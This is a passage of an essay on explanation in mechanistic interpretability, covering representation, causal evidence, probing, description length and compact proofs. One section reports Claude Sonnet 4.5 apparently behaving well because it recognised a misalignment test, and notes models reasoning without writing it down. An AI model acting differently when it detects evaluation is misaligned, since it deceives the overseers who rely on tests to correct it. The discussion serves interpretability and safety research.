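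The philosopher Nicholas Shea takes a stricter position. As Geiger and colleagues describe his 2007 view, we are justified in saying that a system represents something only if the supposed representation plays a pivotal role in how the system generalises. They call this sensible, at least when we want to predict unseen cases of a broad task, but their own condition concerns only whether a claim is a good explanation. If we use an unrestricted map to find *right* in a network by matching one input at a time, they can say that the network implements the algorithm and that this tells us little. Under Shea's condition, we would not be justified in saying that the network represents whether c = d.

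Shea's condition blocks trivial claims about representation before anyone uses them to explain something. But it may also treat identical networks differently. Suppose two networks end up with the same weights, but one saw every possible input during training and the other saw only half. Only the second has had to generalise, so on a strict reading of the condition, its inner states may represent something while the identical states of the first do not. A defender could answer that the first network would also have generalised if it had seen fewer examples. But then we need to find out what a network would have done under different training, which is harder than finding out what it does now.

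### Which evidence supports which claim?

Two papers from 2026 try to stop researchers from claiming more than their evidence supports. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, use a classification of causal questions by the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It has three levels, and evidence at one level does not justify claims at the next. Their main example is a language model's refusal of harmful requests. (A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it should refuse.)

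| Question | What a positive result supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Do certain activations go together with refusal? | Researchers can read refusal from this layer | Whether the layer computes or represents refusal |
| Does changing the activations change how often the model refuses? | Changes at this layer affect refusal under the tested conditions | Whether this is *the* mechanism, and whether the effect extends to new jailbreaks |
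| For one prompt that jailbroke the model, which change would have caused a refusal? | This change would have worked in this run | Whether it would work for other prompts |

According to Joshi and colleagues, researchers often have evidence from the first or second level and draw conclusions that need the third. A sparse autoencoder and the description of one of its latents provide first-level evidence. Removing a circuit and observing the effect provides second-level evidence.

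They consider claims at the third level largely unverifiable without controlled data. That seems too pessimistic about single runs. A researcher who has saved a prompt and the model's weights can repeat the run with one activation changed, whereas a doctor cannot go back and give the same patient a different drug at the same moment. The remaining uncertainty is about what the change means, since the researcher may know that it would have produced a refusal without knowing whether it altered the model's representation of harm or something that usually accompanies harm.

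Joshi and colleagues address this with the idea of identifiability. Evidence can often only narrow the options to a group of explanations that would all produce the same results. They compare this to two iron filings that look and weigh the same, where only a magnet reveals that one is magnetised. The sparse shift autoencoder is a more practical example. It learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown concepts, and a theorem guarantees, under certain assumptions, that it recovers whatever varied between them. But if sentiment and topic always change together in the data, it cannot separate them. This is the same problem as with x and y, and the remedy is again to find cases in which one changes without the other.

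A result at any of the three levels in the table may not apply to new cases, so moving up a level isn't enough to show that it does. Researchers also need an assumption about what stays the same between the tested cases and the new ones, and Joshi and colleagues want them to state it.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) draw on the history of neuroscience. They warn that every result depends on how researchers measure it, and add five principles. Researchers should treat their choice of neurons, features or circuits as a hypothesis. They should distinguish information that is present from information the network uses, and evidence that a component matters from evidence of what it does. They should then find out how the components' roles depend on one another. Finally, they should check which parts of the explanation stay the same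 under other conditions, and reconsider their original choice of components if necessary.

A component can matter to a behavior without doing what it seems to do. When experimenters suddenly silence one region of a zebra finch's brain, its singing is disrupted at once, but after permanent damage to the same region, the song recovers. The sudden loss had disturbed downstream circuits. The backup heads in GPT-2 are a reason for similar caution when inferring what a component does from the effect of removing it.

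The fifth principle uses generalisation to choose the level of explanation. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which a circuit's components changed with training or model size while the algorithm stayed roughly the same. In such cases, the algorithm is a better candidate for a lasting explanation than a list of attention heads.

But stability alone is too easy to achieve if researchers can keep making their description more abstract. "The model finds the name of the person who receives something" is true of every model that solves the name task, whatever its circuit, so it doesn't describe the mechanism. An abstract explanation must therefore still make falsifiable predictions about interventions. Hu and colleagues ask for such predictions when researchers assign a role to a component, and researchers should also make them each time they move to a more abstract explanation.

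### Is it enough for an explanation to be useful?

Some of the largest interpretability teams now judge their work mainly by its practical results. In Nanda, Engels and colleagues' *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), Google DeepMind's team reports that it has moved away from ambitious reverse-engineering. It now tries to directly solve problems that matter for AI safety, and measures progress on proxy tasks, which stand in for the real goal. The paper also recommends starting with simple methods, such as prompting or probing, and designing new ones only when these fail.

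A year later, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) described a similar change at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. The interpretability team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of neural networks completely, but it now gives more weight to research that could help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss problems.

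Usefulness sometimes makes the worry about trivial explanations unnecessary. Suppose a company uses a probe to flag dangerous requests and regularly checks a sample of requests by hand. If the probe catches most of the dangerous ones, it is useful, even if it detects a certain style of writing and the researchers have mislabelled it "danger". The company can measure how well the probe works without explaining the model.

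This holds only while conditions stay the same. The probe on the price task was excellent until the currency format changed. If we cannot test a tool under the conditions in which we will rely on it, we need a reason other than its past score to expect it to work. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a largely sympathetic review of the DeepMind proposal, makes the related criticism that the proposal does not explain how researchers would notice that a proxy task had stopped tracking the real goal. Joshi and colleagues likewise see causal analysis as a way to specify when success on a proxy should carry over.

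In other cases, the useful result itself depends on an explanation. *Balancing Rigor and Utility* gives the example of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which scored a suspiciously perfect 0% on a test for misaligned behaviour. One explanation was that the model behaved well because it recognised the test. When researchers subtracted a vector associated with awareness of evaluation from the model's activations, the score rose to 8%, which the review considers more believable.

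The new score is more believable only if the vector represents awareness of being evaluated. If subtracting it also damaged the model's judgement in some other way, the additional bad behaviour might not be evidence of how the model acts when it thinks nobody is testing it. We cannot defend the score by calling it useful, because its usefulness is what is in doubt. Researchers would need to subtract other vectors of the same size, and check whether the original vector also changes the model's behaviour in situations unrelated to tests.

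The investigations that Lindsey describes depend on explanations even more. When a Claude model has done something unwanted, investigators often want to know what it was "thinking" at the time. This question concerns one past event, so there may be no proxy task for it. An account of the model's reasons could satisfy everyone and lead to a change in training, and still be wrong. It helps prevent the next incident only if it identifies what influenced the model, so a useful explanation here must also be non-trivial.

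## Can simplicity separate real explanations from fitted ones?

A lookup table can connect a network to almost any algorithm for its task, but it needs a new entry for every input. The link between temperature and molecular energy is one short equation that covers every ideal gas. This difference suggests charging an explanation for its linking assumptions as well as its mistakes. If we measure everything in bits, then

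total cost = length of the algorithm + length of the map + length of the remaining errors.

The last term is the number of bits it takes to correct the explanation wherever it disagrees with the network. Of two explanations of the same network, we prefer the one with the lower total. This is a version of the minimum description length principle, which Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. According to *Minimum Description Length Revisited* (2019), the principle is that the shortest description of some data provides the best explanation of them.

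### What a map costs

Suppose we want to link a layer's activations to a yes/no property, such as whether c = d, and both answers are equally common. A table needs one bit per input. A direction in a layer with 512 neurons has 512 weights, which take 4,096 bits at 8 bits each. If the direction gives the wrong answer for 5% of inputs, corrections add about 0.286 bits per input. We can leave the algorithm out of the count because it is the same in every case.

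| Inputs | Lookup table | Direction without errors | Direction with 5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 4,096 | 4,382 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 4,096 | 32,736 |

The table is shorter than the direction for 1,000 inputs but much longer for 100,000. A researcher who had a small test set and preferred the simpler explanation would therefore choose the trivial one, because 1,000 answers are too little evidence to justify 512 weights. The comparison also depends on the precision of the weights. At 2 bits each, the direction would take 1,024 bits, almost the same as the table for 1,000 inputs. XOR is an extreme case because it has only four possible inputs, so a table takes four bits, which is less than almost any description of a network's neurons.

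Tables get longer when they have to cover interventions. With 1,000 inputs, there are 999,000 ways to swap a value from one input into another, and a table that lists the required answer for each swap takes 999,000 bits. But the map in the proof by Sutter and colleagues is still short if we measure a map by the length of the shortest program that produces it. The instructions for building the map use the algorithm to work out each entry, so they don't get longer as we add inputs.

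It is simple to describe but takes a lot of computation to run, because it has to carry out the algorithm for every swap. To exclude it, we must either penalize computation, as Aaronson's test for waterfalls does, or require a format that can't express such instructions, like a plain list of weights.

### Description length for probes

Researchers first tried this idea on probes. In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Elena Voita and Ivan Titov imagine that Alice and Bob both have a network's activations, but only Alice has the labels. She wants to send him the labels in as few bits as possible. She can send a probe, followed by corrections to its predictions. The message then costs

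−log₂(α(θ)εᵐ) − Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | xᵢ).

The first term is the length of the message Alice needs to describe the probe. The probe has m weights θ, which Alice states to a precision of ε, and α is a prior distribution that Alice and Bob agreed on beforehand. Weights that are less likely under the prior take longer to describe. The second term is the probe's loss summed over all the labels y, given the activations x.

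Voita and Titov used two more efficient versions of this code. One uses fewer bits for weights whose exact values hardly matter. In the other, Alice never sends the probe. She sends the labels of the first 0.1% of the words without using a probe, and she and Bob each train the same probe on them. She uses this probe to encode the next batch of labels in fewer bits, then they both retrain the probe and repeat the process with the next batch. If the labels follow a regular pattern in the activations, the probe learns it early and the rest of the message is short.

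They then repeated Hewitt and Liang's comparison between parts of speech and random labels on ELMo, with about 950,000 words and a probe with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons. The code lengths below are for the first of these codes, in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, parts of speech (%) | Accuracy, random labels (%) | Cost, parts of speech | Cost, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
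| Word vectors | 93.7 | 96.3 | 163 | 267 |
| First | 97.5 | 91.9 | 85 | 470 |
| Second | 97.3 | 89.4 | 103 | 612 |

On the word vectors, the probe was more accurate on the random labels, but sending them took over 60% more bits. Across ten probe designs, accuracy on this layer was higher for the random labels eight times, but their description length was never shorter. The method also removed neurons that took more bits to describe than they saved. On the first layer, it left 55 and 35 neurons in the probe's two hidden layers for parts of speech, and 272 and 260 for the random labels.

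Results for networks with random weights were less clear. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word vectors and randomised the layers above them. For parts of speech on the first layer, this increased the code length from 209,000 to 273,000 bits on a larger dataset. But when the probe decided whether two phrases referred to the same thing, the code length for the trained network's second layer was slightly longer than the random network's under one code (56,800 against 54,300 bits) and shorter under the other (55,000 against 65,000).

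Researchers still use the method, and *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) describes both codes. *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors* (Whitney, Song and colleagues, 2020) shows with an example that description length also depends on the amount of data. The label is 1 if certain digits in a string of zeros and ones add up to an odd number. One representation of the string is the label with errors in, say, 10% of cases, and the other is the raw string. With few examples, the noisy label ranks higher, because a probe can copy it and be right 90% of the time. With enough examples, the ranking reverses, because a probe can work out from the raw strings which digits matter and make no mistakes.

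Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target loss for a probe and measuring how many examples, or how many extra bits, the probe needs to reach it. The result no longer depends on dataset size, but researchers have to choose the target loss.

### Keeping accuracy and complexity apart

*Pareto Probing* measures a probe's complexity and accuracy separately instead of combining them into one score. It trains many probes of different complexity and keeps those for which no other probe is both simpler and more accurate. These probes form a frontier, which shows the best accuracy available at each level of complexity. For linear probes, it measures complexity by the size of the weights or the number of independent directions the probe uses. For larger probes, it measures how well the probe can memorise shuffled labels.

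They compared BERT with simpler word vectors in five languages. When they measured complexity by the size of the weights, either fastText or vectors that only identify the word beat BERT at every level on parts of speech in Basque, Finnish and Turkish. A dictionary built from the training labels already gets 72% to 87% of parts of speech right, so a simple probe does best when it can easily read which word is present. On the harder task of reconstructing the grammatical structure of whole sentences, BERT did much better than fastText in English, scoring 0.57 for its whole frontier against 0.40. In Marathi, fastText was slightly ahead, at 0.27 against 0.25.

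Neither method determines how much complexity a given gain in accuracy is worth. With a frontier, the researcher must choose, because a problem with two competing goals has no single best solution. Description length does set a rate, by counting one bit of probe the same as one bit of error, but the length of the probe depends on the prior. *Pareto Probing* points out that one can always "hack" the prior to favour particular probes, so it also uses shuffled labels to measure complexity. Choosing an alignment map involves the same trade-off.

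### Simplicity among other virtues

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, start from a definition of the field. A mechanistic explanation must be about the network, not the software around it. It must refer to real things inside the network (they call this "ontic"), give an unbroken chain of causes, and make predictions that could turn out false. They also want the steps of the explanation to match the activations at each layer, not only the outputs.

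This definition describes the goal well, but it doesn't help much in deciding whether an explanation has reached it. The supposed carry variable in Llama is about the network, makes testable predictions and appears to fit into a causal chain, but researchers disagree about whether it is real. Matching steps to activations also requires a map, so we can't use the definition to decide which maps to allow.

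Ayonrinde and Jaburi connect understanding with compression, because a good explanation uses regularities to describe many observations briefly. They add that compression isn't enough. A zip file is shorter than the original file, but reading it rarely helps anyone understand the contents.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) then lists virtues for choosing between explanations that meet the definition. It draws on four approaches in the philosophy of science and gives most weight to simplicity, success with new data, and being hard to vary. It measures simplicity in three ways. Parsimony is the number of things an explanation mentions, conciseness is its length in bits given what we already know, and complexity is the length of the shortest program that generates it. Suppose a table labels each of 100,000 numbers "yes" if it is prime and "no" otherwise. The table counts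 as one thing, as a direction does, so parsimony doesn't distinguish them. The table isn't concise if we write out every answer, which takes 100,000 bits, but its complexity is low because a few lines of code can generate it.

The choice of simplicity measure matters in practice for sparse autoencoders. Researchers usually try to keep the number of active latents small, which is a measure of parsimony. This can reward splitting one feature into several narrower ones, which makes the list of latents longer. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that description length avoids this, because each latent takes more bits to identify in a longer list.

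An explanation E is hard to vary if no small change to it increases

log Acc(E) − k(E),

where Acc(E) is the probability that E gives to the data and k(E) is its complexity. Apart from the sign, this is the total cost again, with errors and length added together. A fudge factor that improves the fit has to earn back its own length. But the definition compares an explanation only with close variants. Two quite different algorithms can both be hard to vary, so this virtue cannot choose between them. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard the right measure of simplicity as an open problem.

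Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, come closest to judging explanations by both simplicity and error in practice. They set a limit on the errors and look for the simplest explanation within it. They can do this because a network's behaviour, unlike most scientific data, contains no measurement noise. They also require the description of each part to be detailed enough to reconstruct what the part does. Calling a component "a mathematical function" is true and very short but fails this requirement.

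Gauderis and colleagues divide the complexity of an explanation into the bits needed to describe the network's parts and wiring and the bits needed to connect those parts to human concepts. Redescribing the network helps only if it removes at least as many bits from the first as it adds to the second. For example, a redescription that shortens the wiring by 500 bits does not help if the new parts take 700 more bits to interpret. Gauderis and colleagues admit that the number of bits needed for interpretation depends on the interpreter's goals and prior knowledge. Their framework is theoretical so far, and they give no way to measure this number directly.

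### Shorter proofs from better explanations

In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) measure simplicity by computation instead. They use an explanation to prove that a network's accuracy is at least a certain value. Running the network on every possible input also proves this, but takes a very long time. If we understand how the network works, we should be able to skip most of that computation.

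Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63, a task with 16,777,216 possible inputs. The networks pay more attention to larger numbers, giving each about 3.4 times as much as the number just below it, and then copy whatever they attend to. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 kinds of proof that use this explanation to different degrees. Wherever a proof leaves something unexplained, it has to assume the worst case.

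| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average (%) | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.9 | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) |
| Use the division into separate paths | 95.3 | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) |
| Use most of the explanation | 70.2 | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |
| The same, with cruder estimates | 34.9 | 2²¹ (about 2 million) |

The proof based on separate paths needs to check only lists with at most three different numbers, because for this type of network, correct answers on the right set of these simpler lists guarantee a correct answer on the original list. The shorter proofs replace parts of the network with approximations, and their guarantees were better for networks that the approximations fitted more closely. The last two rows show that the guarantee also depends on the skill of the proof's writer.

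This approach handles lookup tables better than counting bits does. The proof must be valid even if the explanation is wrong, so the table's entries have to be checked by running the network on every input again. However, the theorem is only about accuracy, so the method cannot distinguish between two accounts of a network's inner workings that lead to equally short proofs with the same guarantee.

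Trying to prove a network's accuracy from an explanation can sometimes settle disagreements. Researchers had published two conflicting explanations of networks that learn to combine permutations, for example by finding the single rearrangement of five objects that has the same effect as two others in succession. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) could not get a useful guarantee from either explanation. They found structure that both had missed and proposed a third explanation that combines the two. For permutations of five objects, it gave a proof three times faster than running every input, and it guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks. A failed attempt at a proof is weaker evidence than a successful one, since someone else might find a better proof from the same explanation.

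The main obstacle to scaling to larger networks is that small errors accumulate. Suppose we approximate every layer and assume the worst case each time. If each of ten layers can double the error it receives, an initial error of 0.001 grows to about 1. In practice, errors often cancel out, but Gross and colleagues suspect that in many cases there is no short explanation of why.

*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) tries to produce such proofs automatically. A crosscoder is a sparse autoencoder that describes many layers at once with a single list of latents. The paper shows how to turn one into a proof, but for a language model with 33 million weights, the errors are still too large to give meaningful guarantees beyond single layers of neurons.

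### Simple in which language?

The classic objection to simplicity is that the length of a description depends on the language. In Goodman's example, "All emeralds are grue" is as short as "All emeralds are green". Similarly, we could invent the word "requal" for exactly those activation vectors that a lookup table marks "yes". The map would then be a single word, even though the table has 100,000 entries.

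David Lewis gave an extreme example of this in 1983. Given any theory, we can invent a predicate F that applies to everything in worlds where the theory is true and to nothing in other worlds. We can then state the theory as "Everything is F". Lewis answered that we should compare lengths only in a language whose basic words stand for natural properties, such as mass and charge, which mark real similarities between things.

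Choosing the language before we see the data meets part of the objection, and we don't have to decide which properties are natural. There are 2¹⁰⁰⁰ ways to assign yes or no to 1,000 inputs, but fewer than 2⁹⁰⁰ descriptions shorter than 900 bits. So in any language, fewer than one in 2¹⁰⁰ of these assignments has a description that short, and a researcher who fixed the language in advance is very unlikely to find one by luck. Defining "requal" after seeing the data amounts to adding the whole table of assignments to the language without counting its length.

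We may also be able to measure simplicity in terms of a network's own operations. A layer takes weighted sums and applies a simple non-linear step, so we could count how many of these operations it takes to compute a property from the activations. The architecture fixes the operations, so researchers cannot adjust them to suit an explanation. In the model that plays Othello, a disc can be described as "black" or as "belonging to the player about to move". These descriptions are related much as "green" and "grue" are, since we can define either from the other if we know whose turn it is. Linear probes recover the second far more accurately, so it is the simpler description by this measure, even though people find it less natural.

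Even this language leaves choices open. In a layer with 512 neurons, naming one neuron takes 9 bits, while specifying an arbitrary direction at the precision used above takes 4,096. This strongly favours single-neuron explanations, but Sutter and colleagues note that using neurons as they are assumes they are the right units.

A property can also be simple in the network's language without the network using it. The map that seemed to reveal a carry variable in Llama had the same form as the maps for carries of 1 to 9, so they would all take about the same number of bits to describe. A parasite feature that joins two directions needs a few thousand more bits than a single direction, which matters little if the feature seems to explain 100,000 interventions. An explanation that is short when written as weighted sums may still be hard for people to follow. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the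 best explanation depends partly on the concepts its readers already have.

### What if the real mechanism is complicated?

A network need not be simple. If it has memorised the answers to 100,000 unrelated questions, a table is the correct explanation. Total description length allows for this, because no shorter description would fit. This measure is less reliable when a mechanism is mostly simple. Suppose a component changes the answer on 10 out of 100,000 inputs and takes 500 bits to describe. Listing the ten exceptions takes at most about 17 bits each, or 170 bits in total. The shortest explanation would therefore leave the component out, even though it affects the output. With a million inputs and 100 exceptions, the list would take up to 2,000 bits, and the component would be worth describing.

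Large models may be complicated in other ways. *Understanding AI from the Inside* notes that a single computation may be spread over many components, and that complex behaviour can depend on interactions over a long stretch of generated text. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also consider that there may be "alien concepts", which matter to a network's behaviour but people cannot understand. They call the opposite assumption, that people can understand at least most of what is important, the principle of explanatory optimism. They think the field depends on this principle, but they present it as a conjecture and don't argue for it.

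Gauderis and colleagues suggest a code that gives shorter descriptions to structures people tend to find intelligible, such as parts with few connections. They say that if no redescription of a network is shorter in this code, the network has no simpler interpretation of that kind. In practice, it is hard to show that no shorter redescription exists, because no general procedure can find the shortest program that produces given data. When researchers fail to find a short explanation, the network may really be complicated, or they may not have found the right terms for it.
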